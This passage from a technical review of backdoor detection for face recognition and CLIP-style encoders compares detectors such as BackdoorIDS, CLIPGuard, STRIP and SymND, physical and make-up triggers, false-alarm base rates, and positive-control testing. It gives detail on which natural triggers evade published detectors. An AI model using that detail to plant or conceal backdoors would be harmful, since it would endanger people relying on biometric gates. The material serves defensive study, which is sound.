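2. Cover the squares one after another in random order, without uncovering any, and compute an embedding after each step. Stop when three quarters of the picture is covered, because beyond that point even clean pictures change abruptly.
3. Compute the average cosine distance among the first five embeddings, starting with the untouched picture.
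4. Multiply it by a scaling factor *s* to get a radius.
5. Group all the embeddings with DBSCAN, a clustering method that links points lying within the radius of one another and doesn't need to know the number of clusters in advance.
6. Flag the picture if there is more than one cluster.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *s* is 5. For a triggered face, the first five embeddings are 0.001 apart on average, so the radius is 0.005. The embedding stays almost still for 100 squares and then moves by 0.6, far more than the radius, so DBSCAN finds two clusters. For a clean face, the first five embeddings are 0.01 apart on average, so the radius is 0.05. Each later step moves the embedding by about 0.01, which is within the radius. The last embedding may be far from the first, but a chain of neighbours connects them, so DBSCAN finds one cluster.

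The radius therefore depends on the picture. A triggered picture gets a small radius because its embedding changes little at first, which makes the later jump easier to detect.

The group tested the method on four kinds of backdoor. CLIP, which appears in two rows of the table, is a widely used model that places pictures and captions in the same embedding space. LLaVA is a language model that uses CLIP's image encoder to process images. The last column is for PatchProcessing, an older test that removes or shuffles squares of the picture and checks whether the predicted class changes.

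| Encoder and pictures | Trigger | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Miss rate, PatchProcessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, house numbers | White square, 10% of the image | 4.2% | 17.4% | 15.7% |
| ResNet-34, traffic signs | White square, 10% of the image | 17.3% | 19.2% | 25.3% |
| CLIP with ResNet-50, everyday pictures | Computed patch, 2% of the image | 6.9% | 28.4% | 36.9% |
| CLIP with a transformer, everyday pictures | Computed patch, 2% of the image | 4.2% | 25.8% | 17.0% |
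| LLaVA-1.5, pictures to be captioned | Pattern over the whole image | 3.0% | 23.8% | 59.0% |

The new test missed fewer triggers than PatchProcessing in every row and raised fewer false alarms. Its result for the pattern over the whole image is especially useful because saliency maps and the pasting test have trouble with diffuse triggers. That row includes only 100 triggered pictures, so the 3.0% miss rate represents three misses.

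On traffic signs, the test missed 109 triggered pictures, but the trigger worked on only 49% of those, compared with 90% of the pictures the test caught. Excluding the pictures on which the trigger failed lowers the miss rate to about 10%.

The false alarms are the main problem. At these rates, a gate with 10,000 arrivals a day would stop between 1,700 and 2,800 innocent people. A coarser grid of 8 by 8 squares reduced false alarms from 25.8% to 6.7% for CLIP with a transformer, but raised the miss rate from 4.2% to 13.6%. The group also found that computing the radius from more than five embeddings can bring false alarms close to zero, with a smaller loss of detection. As it stands, the test is better suited to faces that another check has already flagged.

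The group tested no face encoders, and *s* would need to be set again for one. They used 5 for the ResNets and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA, because a clean picture's first few embeddings lie closer together in models trained on very large collections. An inspector would need some clean faces to choose the value, even though the test itself uses none. Image compression is another concern for cameras, because with CLIP's transformer the test stopped detecting triggers once JPEG quality fell below 40 out of 100.

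The corner patch that Le Roux and colleagues used illustrates how the test might work on a face. On a 112-pixel crop, each grid square is 7 pixels wide, so the 15-pixel patch lies almost entirely within four squares. If the backdoor fails once two of them are covered, the jump would come before the program stops in about 95% of cases. In the other 5%, the random order would leave three or four of these squares visible to the end, and no jump would appear.

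One-to-one backdoors fit the theory less well. The encoder has to recognise the impostor as well as the trigger, so covering the face should change the embedding from the start. The radius would then be larger, and the change might be too gradual to split the embeddings into two clusters.

### Covering one cell at a time

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, combine covering with repainting. Their method, CLIPGuard, divides the picture into a grid, covers one cell at a time, and measures how far the embedding moves:

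Δᵢ = ‖E(xᵢ) − E(x)‖

Here x is the original picture and xᵢ is x with cell i covered. If the picture contains a small trigger, covering the trigger's cell should shift the embedding a lot, while covering other cells should shift it very little. Mapping these shifts requires no gradients, so the method works through a server that returns embeddings.

A second model then outlines the objects in the hottest cells, and the program repaints them one at a time. Each object's score is a weighted sum of how far repainting it moves the embedding and how much it reduces the similarity to the captions that best fitted the original picture. Objects that score above a threshold stay repainted. The program also stores the embeddings of past triggers so that it can recognise them faster.

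On STL-10, a set of everyday pictures in ten classes, the average attack success rate over four types of trigger fell from 98.4% to 3.2%. On ten classes from ImageNet, it fell from 98.1% to 4.2%. For a semi-transparent trigger blended into the image, the rate on STL-10 fell to 6.2%, which is surprisingly good for a method that looks for local regions. The paper doesn't explain this, but repainting a few large objects may remove enough of the pattern to stop it working.

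Average accuracy on clean STL-10 pictures fell from 90.0% to 84.0%, so the program evidently repaints some things that it shouldn't. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured only the final classifications, so there is no false alarm rate to compare with the other tests. In one set of tests on the ImageNet pictures, changing from a 4 by 4 grid to an 8 by 8 grid cut the remaining attack success rate from 10.9% to 3.1%. The 8 by 8 grid took just under a second per picture.

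Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy didn't test faces either. The grid would work unchanged with a face encoder, but the captions would not, because a face encoder can't compare an image with text. An operator could compare the image with the stored photograph that the face matched instead. In the example of the two actors, removing the checkerboard reduces Lee's cosine similarity to Atkinson from 0.81 to −0.32.

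Covering an innocent visitor's eyes would also move the embedding far and reduce its similarity to the stored photograph, so both terms of the score would rise. For faces, a useful third term would measure how much closer the repainted face comes to any other enrolled person. That term would be large for Lee and should be small for the visitor.

### Blending in other pictures and adding noise

Removing the trigger should stop a backdoor from working, but almost any other change to the picture should not. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this property to detect triggered pictures while a system is running. The method blends each incoming picture with a series of other pictures and checks which classes the model predicts for the blends. The predictions should be varied and uncertain if the face is clean, but the model should keep predicting the victim's identity if the face has a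 trigger.

The program measures this with entropy, which is low when the model is sure of one answer and high when it spreads its probability over many:

H = −(1/N) Σₙ Σᵢ pₙᵢ log₂ pₙᵢ

N is the number of blends, and pₙᵢ is the probability the model assigns to identity i for blend n. Suppose there are four identities. If the model assigns 97% to the victim and 1% to each of the other three for every blend of a triggered face, H is 0.24. If it assigns 25% to each identity for every blend of a clean face, H is 2. The operator sets a threshold using clean pictures and flags any picture with a lower H.

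For this test to work, the trigger has to survive the blending. A solid sticker mixed equally with another picture is still visible at half strength. The sine wave that Le Roux and colleagues planted starts at a strength of only 0.3, so the same mixture would reduce it to 0.15, and the backdoor might no longer activate. The trigger also has to work on anyone's face. In a one-to-one backdoor, blending in a stranger's face disturbs the impostor's features, so the model's answers may vary as much as they would for a clean picture.

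STRIP needs class probabilities, which an encoder doesn't produce. SymND, a defence specifically for facial representations, adds symmetric noise to the image and treats the face as suspicious if the encoder's embedding barely changes.

In *FIDA*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested SymND on encoders trained on unlabelled faces. The trigger was an altered eyebrow, and classifiers built on the encoders predicted race, emotion or age. In five settings, SymND reduced an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 97.8–99.8% to 1.2–9.7%. In a sixth, the backdoor failed even without a defence.

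These results are more relevant to the airport gate than those on digits and everyday pictures, but the classifiers chose among a few categories instead of comparing identities. The figures also don't include a false alarm rate, so they don't show how many ordinary faces SymND would reject. Stability depends on the photograph as well as the encoder. A sharp, well-lit frontal photograph probably tolerates more noise than a dark or blurred one, so an operator would have to set the threshold using pictures from the camera in use.

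Chen and colleagues also built a backdoor that evaded all the noise-based filters they tried on face encoders. Passing such a filter is therefore weak evidence that a face is harmless.

### What each test assumes and what can imitate a trigger

The tests make different assumptions about the trigger's size, position and type. The third column of the table lists ordinary things that could cause a false alarm, judging by how each test works. The papers on these methods don't report false alarm rates on face encoders.

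| Test | Trigger it assumes | Ordinary things that can imitate it | Face model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasting the region (*SentiNet*) | One compact patch in any position, small enough to leave the face recognisable, that works on anyone | Glasses or a beard closely tied to one identity | Classifier |
| Repainting (Februus) | One visible area of up to a quarter of the image, in any position | A mask or hand that the program replaces with invented features | Classifier |
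| Scoring map shapes (NeuronInspect) | A small, solid patch in a fixed position | A birthmark or accessory that appears in all of one person's training photographs | None |
| Covering square by square (BackdoorIDS) | A patch in any position or a pattern over the whole image that dominates the embedding | A mask or hand that leaves only a few squares of the face visible | None |
| Covering one cell at a time (CLIPGuard) | Mainly a local patch or object, in any position | The eyes of an ordinary face, or dark glasses | None |
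| Blending (STRIP) | Any position, strong enough to survive blending, and effective on anyone | Dark glasses or another high-contrast object that stays visible in every blend | Encoder with a classifier on top |
| Adding noise (SymND) | Any position or type, as long as it keeps the embedding stable | A very clear photograph | Encoder with a classifier on top |

Masks hide half the face, and a clean encoder may also treat the mask as a feature, which makes different people who wear one look more alike. Pasting the same mask onto many faces could therefore produce false matches without any backdoor. Another mask of the same shape with a different colour or print is a better control than random noise of the same size, which hides the face without looking like a mask. A design is suspicious if it is the only one that makes people match the victim, but if every mask does, the encoder performs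 badly on masked faces.

Dark glasses call for the same control. They cover the eyes, so a program that removes them digitally has to invent some of the features that matter most. If the identity changes after repainting, an inspector can't tell whether the glasses had been activating a backdoor or the new eyes happen to resemble someone else's. Trying several repainted versions would help, because invented eyes should produce matches to different people, while a real impostor's remaining features should keep matching the same person.

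A hand in front of the face is easier to rule out because it moves. The operator can check the next frame of the video to see whether the match changes as the hand moves.

At a staffed gate, the most reliable way to hide a region is to ask the visitor to take off the glasses, mask or sticker and then take another photograph. This needs no repainting, leaves no artificial block on the face, and works with any encoder. If the first photograph matches one enrolled person and the second clearly matches another, the object changed the match. If the second matches nobody, the result is less clear, since the impostor in an all-to-one attack may never have enrolled under their own name. The guard can then ask a few colleagues to put the object on. If their photographs match the same enrolled person as the visitor's first one, the object works as a trigger on other people too, though this doesn't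 show whether it exploits a backdoor or carries a pattern computed against a clean encoder. Visitors can't easily remove a tattoo or an altered eyebrow, so in those cases the operator has to edit the photograph instead.

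## Triggers that look like ordinary glasses, make-up or facial features

A backdoor triggered by glasses, lipstick or a smile is harder to find than one triggered by a square of random pixels. Glasses and lipstick sit on the eyes and mouth, which a clean encoder also relies on, so a saliency map that highlights those areas looks normal. They also appear in ordinary photographs. An encoder trained on thousands of people in glasses already represents glasses in its embeddings, so triggered faces may end up among clean ones instead of forming a separate group.

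A trigger as common as glasses or a smile also has a drawback for the attacker, because people who know nothing about the backdoor will sometimes activate it by accident. This gives an inspector a chance to notice it.

### Photographs of people wearing the trigger

Most backdoor experiments add the trigger to existing pictures digitally, but Wenger, Passananti and colleagues (2020) used real objects in *Backdoor Attacks on Facial Recognition in the Physical World*. They used a phone to take 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors. The volunteers wore coloured dot stickers, white tape, small face tattoos in two designs, sunglasses, a bandana and clip-on earrings in three designs. They then adapted public face models to recognise the volunteers, using one object at a time as the trigger for an all-to-one backdoor. Without a backdoor, these classifiers were 99% to 100% accurate.

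To make the attack harder, the group added 65 public figures whose photographs the attacker couldn't alter. The attack success rate was 100% for sunglasses, 99% and 97% for the two tattoos, 98% for the bandana, 85% for the dots and 68% for the tape. The rates for sunglasses and the bandana stayed above 95% in classifiers of up to 500 people.

Earrings worked much less well as triggers. Wenger and colleagues digitally moved the earring to the middle of the face, and the sunglasses and bandana down to the neck, to test whether the object or its position explained this.

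| Object | Network | Attack success, on the face | Attack success, off the face | Clean accuracy, on the face | Clean accuracy, off the face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earring | VGG16 | 99% | 69% | 100% | 91% |
| Earring | ResNet50 | 98% | 58% | 85% | 88% |
| Earring | DenseNet | 100% | 86% | 93% | 63% |
| Bandana | VGG16 | 98% | 72% | 100% | 93% |
| Bandana | ResNet50 | 99% | 88% | 100% | 66% |
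| Bandana | DenseNet | 98% | 95% | 94% | 64% |
| Sunglasses | VGG16 | 99% | 81% | 100% | 90% |
| Sunglasses | ResNet50 | 100% | 73% | 100% | 78% |
| Sunglasses | DenseNet | 95% | 100% | 98% | 82% |

A trigger's position evidently matters more than the object used. Moving the trigger off the face reduced attack success, clean accuracy or both for every backdoor. Wenger and colleagues think that when a network can't make good use of an earring as a trigger, it links the victim's name to facial features of the people in the poisoned photographs, and then gives that name to clean photographs with similar features.

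Some backdoors also misfire on clean faces, and an inspector can look for these without knowing the trigger by counting which names the classifier gives by mistake. If most of the errors name one person, that person may be the backdoor's target. A backdoor triggered by normally worn sunglasses doesn't cause these errors, so this check won't find it.

### How four detectors scored

Wenger and colleagues tested four published detectors against the six objects that worked as triggers. One of them, Neural Cleanse, searches for a small pattern that makes a classifier identify every face as the same person. The table shows the share of backdoored classifiers that Neural Cleanse flagged and the share of triggered images that each of the other three detectors flagged.

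| Object | Neural Cleanse | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 60% | 44% | 43% | 34% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% | 39% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 41% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 43% | 54% | 11% |
| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Bandana | 0% | 45% | 42% | 39% |

These results are far worse than those for digital triggers. Neural Cleanse flagged all four backdoored face classifiers in its original evaluation, and activation clustering sorted 99.97% of handwritten digits correctly. Against physical triggers, retraining without the images that spectral signatures flagged lowered the attack success rate by less than two percentage points. STRIP, which blends other pictures into each input image, missed between 59% and 89% of triggered faces at a 5% false alarm rate, apparently because real objects fade more in the blend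 than bright digital patterns.

The objects themselves may not have caused all of this. The group didn't report scores for digital triggers in the same classifiers, so the comparison is with experiments on other models and data. The amount of poison may also have mattered. A quarter of the training images were poisoned, all with the victim's label. If the other three-quarters were divided evenly among ten people, the poisoned images outnumbered the victim's own by more than three to one. Spectral signatures and activation clustering may have failed partly because they rely on poisoned images being the minority within a label.

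Activation clustering also had a false alarm rate of 58% to 74%. If that is the share of clean images it flagged, it was more likely to flag a clean image than a poisoned one, as expected of a method that picks the wrong group.

Wenger and colleagues attribute the missed detections to clean and triggered pictures activating much the same neurons. In the last hidden layer, the correlation between clean and triggered activations ranged from 0.33 for sunglasses to 0.74 for the filled-in tattoo. Sunglasses should therefore have been the easiest to separate, but activation clustering found only 47% of the pictures with sunglasses, about the average for all six objects. The overlap is probably real, but it doesn't explain why some objects were harder to detect than others.

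### Accessories that activate the backdoor by accident

Wenger and colleagues also photographed the volunteers in 26 other accessories, including hats, scarves, masks and jewellery. More than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, and headbands and hats were among those that activated it most often. An owner who tried the classifier on a few colleagues in winter clothes would soon have noticed that it identified them all as the same person.

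The sunglasses backdoor was more selective. The 26 accessories activated it 20% of the time on average, and only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated it. This was because three of the ten volunteers wore eyeglasses in their clean photographs, which had taught the network to distinguish other glasses from the trigger. When the group removed those three people and retrained the network, all 15 pairs activated the backdoor every time.

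Testing the model on a few colleagues wearing glasses or make-up is therefore an easy way to look for a backdoor, but a negative result is only weak evidence that there isn't one. Large public face collections include many people in glasses, so a backdoored encoder trained on such a collection may respond only to glasses very similar to the attacker's. The search by Raj and colleagues, which automates this test, has the same limitation.

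Digitally added objects seem to be a reasonable substitute for worn ones. When Wenger and colleagues trained classifiers on faces with sunglasses and bandanas pasted on, real sunglasses and bandanas activated the backdoor about as often as the pasted ones did.

### Smiles and make-up

In *FaceHack*, Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020) used facial expressions, such as a smile or arched eyebrows, as triggers, along with photo filters that make a face look older, younger, smiling or made-up. These triggers change the whole face and look different on each person, so Neural Cleanse has no single small pattern to find. Sarkar and colleagues report that their triggers got past state-of-the-art defences, including Neural Cleanse and ABS, which changes the activity of individual neurons to see whether the output changes unexpectedly.

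However, a later paper on make-up triggers says that FaceHack "fails to achieve significant attack effectiveness". That paper promotes a rival attack, but if its claim is correct, the evasion is weaker evidence against a detector, because the backdoor it missed barely works.

Sarkar and colleagues argue that facial expressions suit an attacker at a border because officers can't remove them as they would a pair of glasses. Officers can't remove the shape of someone's eyebrows either, but they can ask a traveller to stop smiling and then take another photograph.

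A backdoor that makes any two smiling people match should also be easy to find with the right test collection. CelebA, a public set of celebrity photographs, has labels for smiles, arched eyebrows, narrowed eyes and slightly open mouths. An inspector could take pairs of different people who are both smiling, count how many the encoder matches, and do the same for pairs who aren't smiling. A clean encoder may also wrongly match smiling people slightly more often, so the inspector would need to run the same pairs through one for comparison. Nobody appears to have tried this test on a backdoored encoder, and it would miss a one-to-one backdoor unless the collection included the impostor.

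*MakeupAttack* (Sun, Jing and colleagues, 2024) tested make-up triggers on classifiers of 62 people from PubFig, a collection of celebrity photographs, and 270 people from VGGFace2. The average attack success rate was 96.0% on PubFig and 99.8% on VGGFace2, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean faces. Some fainter triggers needed more data. Slightly warping the image, for example, worked on 99.9% of VGGFace2 faces but only 23.6% of PubFig faces, where the classifiers had far fewer photographs of each person.

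Two of the detectors that Sun and colleagues tried, STRIP and spectral signatures, depend on choosing a threshold. For both, the scores of clean faces and faces with make-up overlapped so much that the researchers found no usable threshold. They showed this in plots but gave no miss rates. Spectral signatures relies on latent separability, meaning that the embeddings of clean and triggered faces form separate groups, but the embeddings of faces with make-up were scattered among the clean ones.

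Sun and colleagues concluded that the make-up backdoor bypasses Neural Cleanse, but their measurements are not conclusive. The smallest pattern that turned every face into the victim had a size of under 40 when the trigger was a white square of 8 by 8 pixels, and over 160 when it was make-up. However, they searched only for the victim's pattern, while Neural Cleanse compares that pattern with those of other identities. In the original VGG-Face tests, it correctly flagged patterns of size 311 and 574. Whether 160 would have stood out among 62 or 270 identities is unknown.

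### Heat maps that look normal

Sun and colleagues also made Grad-CAM maps, which highlighted the white square when it was the trigger but, with make-up, highlighted the central parts of the face, as in a clean model. Wenger and colleagues found much the same using a method closely related to Grad-CAM, but with earrings the maps highlighted the face for a different reason. The network made little use of the earrings, which is also why the attack often failed.

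Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) give the clearest comparison of patch and natural triggers in *Is It Possible to Backdoor Face Forgery Detection with Natural Triggers?* They studied forgery detectors, which decide whether a picture of a face is real or computer-generated, not models that recognise people. The backdoor makes the detector accept a generated face as real.

When the trigger was a white square in the lower right corner, Grad-CAM highlighted mostly that corner, outside the face. It highlighted the mouth when the trigger was a broad smile, alone or combined with a younger-looking face, and the whole face when the trigger was a rough skin texture. An inspector would investigate the first map but probably accept the other two.

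A forgery detector has only two possible outputs and may normally rely on different parts of a picture than a face encoder does. A saliency map that highlights the mouth would be even less unusual for a face encoder, because the mouth helps to identify people.

Han and colleagues also tested the backdoors on pictures rotated by 10 degrees. The white square's success rate fell from 99.8% to 11.0%, mostly because the rotation pushed the square out of the picture. The natural triggers still worked at least 98.4% of the time. Checking whether the model's answer changes when the picture is altered would therefore detect the white square but not a natural trigger such as a smile.

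People weren't much better at spotting natural triggers. The group showed pictures to 22 participants and asked which ones looked poisoned.

| Pictures | Share that participants called poisoned |
|---|---|
| Clean | 2.3% |
| White square | 61.4% |
| Cartoon blended over the face | 100% |
| Rough skin texture | 11.4% |
| Smile | 13.6% |
| Smile and younger face | 9.1% |

The percentages are consistent with only 44 judgements per row, so the differences between the three natural triggers are not meaningful. The gap between these triggers and the blended cartoon is far too large to be due to chance.

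### A sticky note on two different days

Le Roux and colleagues first tested their beige sticky note digitally. When they pasted pictures of it onto faces, the encoder matched 100% of the pairs. They then photographed people holding a real note, nine times over two days. The complete system's success rate was about 70% for pairs from the same day and around 20% for pairs from different days. They attribute the difference to changes in conditions such as lighting.

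The lower figure is more relevant to an airport gate, because the accomplice enrols on one day and the impostor arrives on another. But even 20% is unsafe, because an impostor who could try five times would have about a two-in-three chance of getting through if attempts were independent.

The group also found several ways to stop the trigger from working:

- covering two or more sides of the note with the hand
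- crossing the note out with a pen
- drawing over two or more of its sides
- drawing a large circle on it
- squeezing it so that light fell on it unevenly

They concluded that the backdoor needs clean edges and a large area of plain beige.

An inspector who tests a suspicious pattern on paper could easily get a false negative, even just from fingers covering two edges. The inspector should print several copies, hold them in different ways, keep some flat and bend others, and photograph them under different lights on at least two days. Pairs of pictures from the same day match more often, so they are better for finding out whether a backdoor exists, while pairs from different days give a better idea of the danger in use.

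If a trigger works on 20% of pairs, an inspector who tries five has about a one in three chance of seeing no match. The inspector would need 14 independent pairs to bring that chance below 5%. Pairs that share a person or a lighting setup aren't independent, so an inspector using them would need more than 14.

Some physical triggers are more robust. Wenger and colleagues filmed volunteers in the bandana with a different phone in a new setting, and the backdoor worked on 95% of the still images. Sunglasses and the bandana also kept working under heavy blurring, compression and noise. But the classifiers had been trained on real photographs of the same volunteers, which makes the task easier than matching two strangers through a whole recognition system.

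### Asking vision-language models to find the trigger

If natural triggers don't stand out inside the face model, a different model can examine the picture instead. In TrueBiometric, the August 2025 system by Wahida and colleagues, five vision-language models vote on whether a picture contains a trigger. The group tested it on 100 pictures each from PubFig and LFW, which contain celebrity faces, and CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles. Between 10 and 17 pictures in each set had a trigger, either make-up added by a program or a hidden pattern.

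The vote detected every poisoned picture (the reported 100%), but wrongly flagged five clean pictures from PubFig, one from LFW and two from CIFAR-10. The table shows the results for the two face datasets.

| Model | False alarm rate, PubFig | Miss rate, PubFig | False alarm rate, LFW | Miss rate, LFW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 13.3% | 20% | 20.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9% | 0% | 26.5% | 0% |
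| Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.8% | 30% | 7.2% | 0% |
| o4-mini-high | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Majority vote | 5.6% | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |

GPT-4.1 made no mistakes on faces, so the vote did worse than its best member. All five false alarms on PubFig came from the same three models agreeing. If their errors had been independent, the three would likely have wrongly agreed about twice. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the models tend to flag the same clean pictures.

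The face datasets contained only 27 poisoned pictures, so catching all of them is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 10%. The combined false alarm rate on faces was 3.5%. At that rate, about 350 innocent people would be flagged each day at a gate with 10,000 daily arrivals, as would about 140,000 pictures in a training set of 4 million. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

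The instructions made the task easier by listing what the models should look for: stickers, unnatural lipstick or eyeshadow, and hats or glasses that "appear digitally inserted". This suits a training set edited on a computer. Real glasses worn by a visitor at a gate show no signs of editing, so a model that followed the instructions should not flag them. Wahida and colleagues didn't test real accessories like those in Wenger and colleagues' photographs.

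More fundamentally, the five models vote without using the installed face recognition encoder, so the result is the same whether or not that encoder has a backdoor. TrueBiometric therefore detects pictures with something odd in them but can't show that a backdoor exists. An actor in stage make-up would set off the alarm at a gate even if its encoder were clean. To learn whether the make-up matters, the operator still has to compare the encoder's matches with and without it.

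The second half of the system, which adds noise to cancel the trigger, does use a recognition model, but only a closed-set classifier trained on clean pictures. The program changes a flagged picture step by step until this classifier gives the correct name. The group reports that this always worked, but that is weak evidence that the noise removes triggers. The program could change each pixel by up to 55% of its full range on PubFig and 66% on LFW, and adversarial attacks can make a classifier give almost any chosen name with much smaller changes. The program also needs the correct name in advance. This is available for correctly labelled training images, but not at a gate, where the system has to identify the visitor. If the operator supplied the visitor's claimed name, the noise would make an impostor look more like the victim.

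## Setting thresholds and judging a claimed detection

Most backdoor tests produce a score, and an inspector has to decide how extreme a score must be to raise an alarm. The inspector has no triggered faces to guide this choice, but can set the threshold with clean faces alone, as Khan and colleagues did for their layer comparison. Clean faces can't show how many attacks the test will miss at that threshold.

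In model pairing, a low score is suspicious. An operator who wants a false alarm rate of 1% can score 10,000 clean faces and put the threshold just above the 100th lowest score. The true rate is then probably between 0.8% and 1.2%. For a rate of 0.1%, the threshold depends on only the ten lowest scores, and the true rate could be from about 0.05% to 0.17%. Setting the lower rate with the same relative precision takes 100,000 faces. The faces should come from many different people, because someone with unusual glasses may set off the alarm in every photograph.

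### Using the right cameras and the right people

The clean faces should come from the same cameras as the test images, because blur, lighting and head position affect the scores. A mismatch in these conditions may explain some of the false alarms that patches set off when Unnervik and colleagues tested clean pairs of encoders.

The false alarm rate also depends on the mix of same-person and different-person pairs being compared. Khan and colleagues treated the two as equally likely, but they note that most comparisons at a border are between two pictures of the same person. Suppose a test wrongly flags 0.02% of same-person pairs and 0.18% of different-person pairs. Its false alarm rate would be 0.1% in an even mix, close to 0.02% at a passport gate, and close to 0.18% in a search through a large gallery. The passport gate's operator could therefore use a more sensitive setting.

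### Who sets off the false alarms

A test can have an acceptable overall false alarm rate and still wrongly flag some groups far more often than others. Suppose 5% of visitors wear a head covering, and the test wrongly flags 10% of them but only 0.53% of everyone else. The overall false alarm rate is about 1%, but people with head coverings are wrongly flagged about 19 times as often as other visitors and account for about half of all false alarms.

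Differences like this are plausible. Chen and colleagues, who used an altered eyebrow as a trigger in *FIDA*, point out that glasses, facial hair, lip colour and eyebrow shape vary with age, gender expression, culture and facial structure. Some people may therefore resemble a trigger unintentionally. They compared how well their attack worked on five racial groups and found some differences, but left the false alarm rates of defences to future work. Nobody appears to have published false alarm rates by race, age, sex or clothing for a backdoor test on a face encoder.

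An operator can measure the false-alarm rate for each group of visitors if the group is large enough. A sample of 10,000 visitors might include 500 with head coverings. Five false alarms among those 500 would suggest a rate of 1%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.3%.

It is safer to use one threshold for everyone and make the follow-up check quick than to set a more lenient threshold for people in glasses. The lenient threshold would even out the false alarms, but an attacker could put on glasses to benefit from it. Most visitors can take off their glasses for a second photograph. Some will not want to remove a religious head covering, so the operator needs another check for them, such as an officer comparing the face with the passport.

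### Why most alarms at a gate are false

Suppose a system checks 100,000 faces a day and 10 of them carry a trigger. The test has a false alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 49.3%, as model pairing did in its hardest checkerboard case at that setting. Then

false alarms = 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000

real alarms = 10 × (1 − 0.493) ≈ 5

Only about 1 alarm in 200 is real. The next table repeats the calculation with other error rates. The first two rows use rates measured for the same pair of encoders at two thresholds, and the last two use illustrative rates.

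| False alarm rate | Miss rate | False alarms a day | Attacks caught, out of 10 | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.3% | 1,000 | 5.1 | 1 in 200 |
| 0.1% | 91.25% | 100 | 0.9 | 1 in 115 |
| 1% | 0% | 1,000 | 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 100 | 9.5 | 1 in 12 |

A test with a 1% false alarm rate would be right only once in 100 alarms, even if it never missed an attack. A stricter threshold removes most of the false alarms, but in the second row it also misses most of the attacks. Achieving the results in the last row requires a better test.

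Ten attacks a day is also a lot. With one attack a year, the first test would produce 365,000 false alarms a year and have about an even chance of catching the attacker. By the time of the attack, the guards would probably have stopped taking the alarm seriously.

A second test on the flagged faces helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. With a false alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 5%, it would reduce the 1,000 false alarms in the first row to 10 and keep 4.8 of the 5.1 attacks, so about one in three remaining alarms would be real. But if large dark glasses set off both tests, many more false alarms will remain.

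Because nearly all alarms are false, the daily count also tracks the false alarm rate. If it jumps from 1,000 to 3,000, the cause is most likely a new lamp or a cold morning when many people are wearing scarves, and the operator should check whether the threshold is still appropriate.

### Testing a model once

A customer who tests an encoder before installing it makes one decision rather than 100,000 a day. Someone who tests ten encoders a year with a 5% false alarm rate can expect one false alarm every two years, which would require a retest. The customer can therefore accept a higher false alarm rate to miss fewer backdoors.

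Repeating the same test adds little, because whatever caused the first result is still in the model. A different test is better, but different tests often make the same mistakes. The best evidence of this comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Research teams built backdoor detectors, and NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, ran them on models the teams had never seen.

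*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged as backdoored. These made up between 1% and 14% of the clean models in each of 12 rounds. In some rounds they had received more adversarial training than other clean models, but the evaluators found no cause that held in every round. Because different detectors can wrongly flag the same clean model, agreement from a second detector is weaker evidence of a backdoor than it would be if their errors were independent.

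### Positive controls

A test that finds nothing may simply not work on the encoder in question. To check this, an inspector can plant a known backdoor in a copy of the encoder and see whether the test finds it. This is a positive control:

1. Make several copies of the encoder and keep them away from the live system.
2. Train some copies further on clean faces only. These negative controls show whether the extra training alone sets off the test.
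3. Train other copies for equally long on the same faces plus relabelled pictures with an obvious trigger, such as a bright square. Confirm on new photographs that the trigger works and that the copy still recognises clean faces.
4. Fix the threshold, then have someone who doesn't know which copy is which run the test.
5. Repeat with fainter and more natural triggers, backdoors that work less often, and one-to-one backdoors, until the test stops finding them.

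If the supplier's encoder already has a backdoor, every copy will probably inherit it. An alarm on a positive control therefore counts as evidence only if the negative controls raise no alarm.

Step 5 shows the limits of the test. Neural Cleanse, for example, found most of the backdoors triggered by coloured dots but none of those triggered by a bandana. An inspector who tested it only on dots would have badly overestimated how well it detects backdoors.

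A few successes don't show that the miss rate is low. A test that finds all 10 planted backdoors could still have a true miss rate of about 26%. It would have to find 59 out of 59 to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, and that bound would apply only to backdoors like the ones planted.

Testing a detector on retrained copies of one model can also make it look better than it is. Reese and colleagues found that backdoors were much easier to detect when all the models came from one source model, because a detector could examine how the weights had changed. TrojAI therefore trained models from scratch where possible. A weight comparison that works on retrained copies may fail on an encoder that a supplier trained from scratch. Trigger searches, by contrast, worked better on models trained from scratch.

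If a test checks faces as they arrive, its control should include the camera. Staff can wear the planted trigger in front of the camera on several days and send the images to the backdoored copy instead of the live encoder.

### What a negative result means

After running these controls, an inspector can say that the test usually finds certain kinds of backdoor and found none in this encoder. How reassuring that is depends on which other kinds of backdoor are plausible.

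Suppose a customer thinks there is a 1% chance that an encoder has a backdoor, and the test has a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 5%. If the test finds nothing, then

chance of a backdoor = (0.01 × 0.10) / (0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.1%

The negative result has reduced the risk to about a tenth of its earlier level. Now suppose that half of the plausible backdoors are of a kind the test can't detect, such as one-to-one backdoors in a test built for all-to-one. The overall miss rate is then 55%, and a negative result lowers the chance of a backdoor only from 1% to about 0.6%.

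### Questions to ask about a published result

Was the model an open-set encoder or a closed-set classifier? Success on a classifier may not carry over to an encoder.

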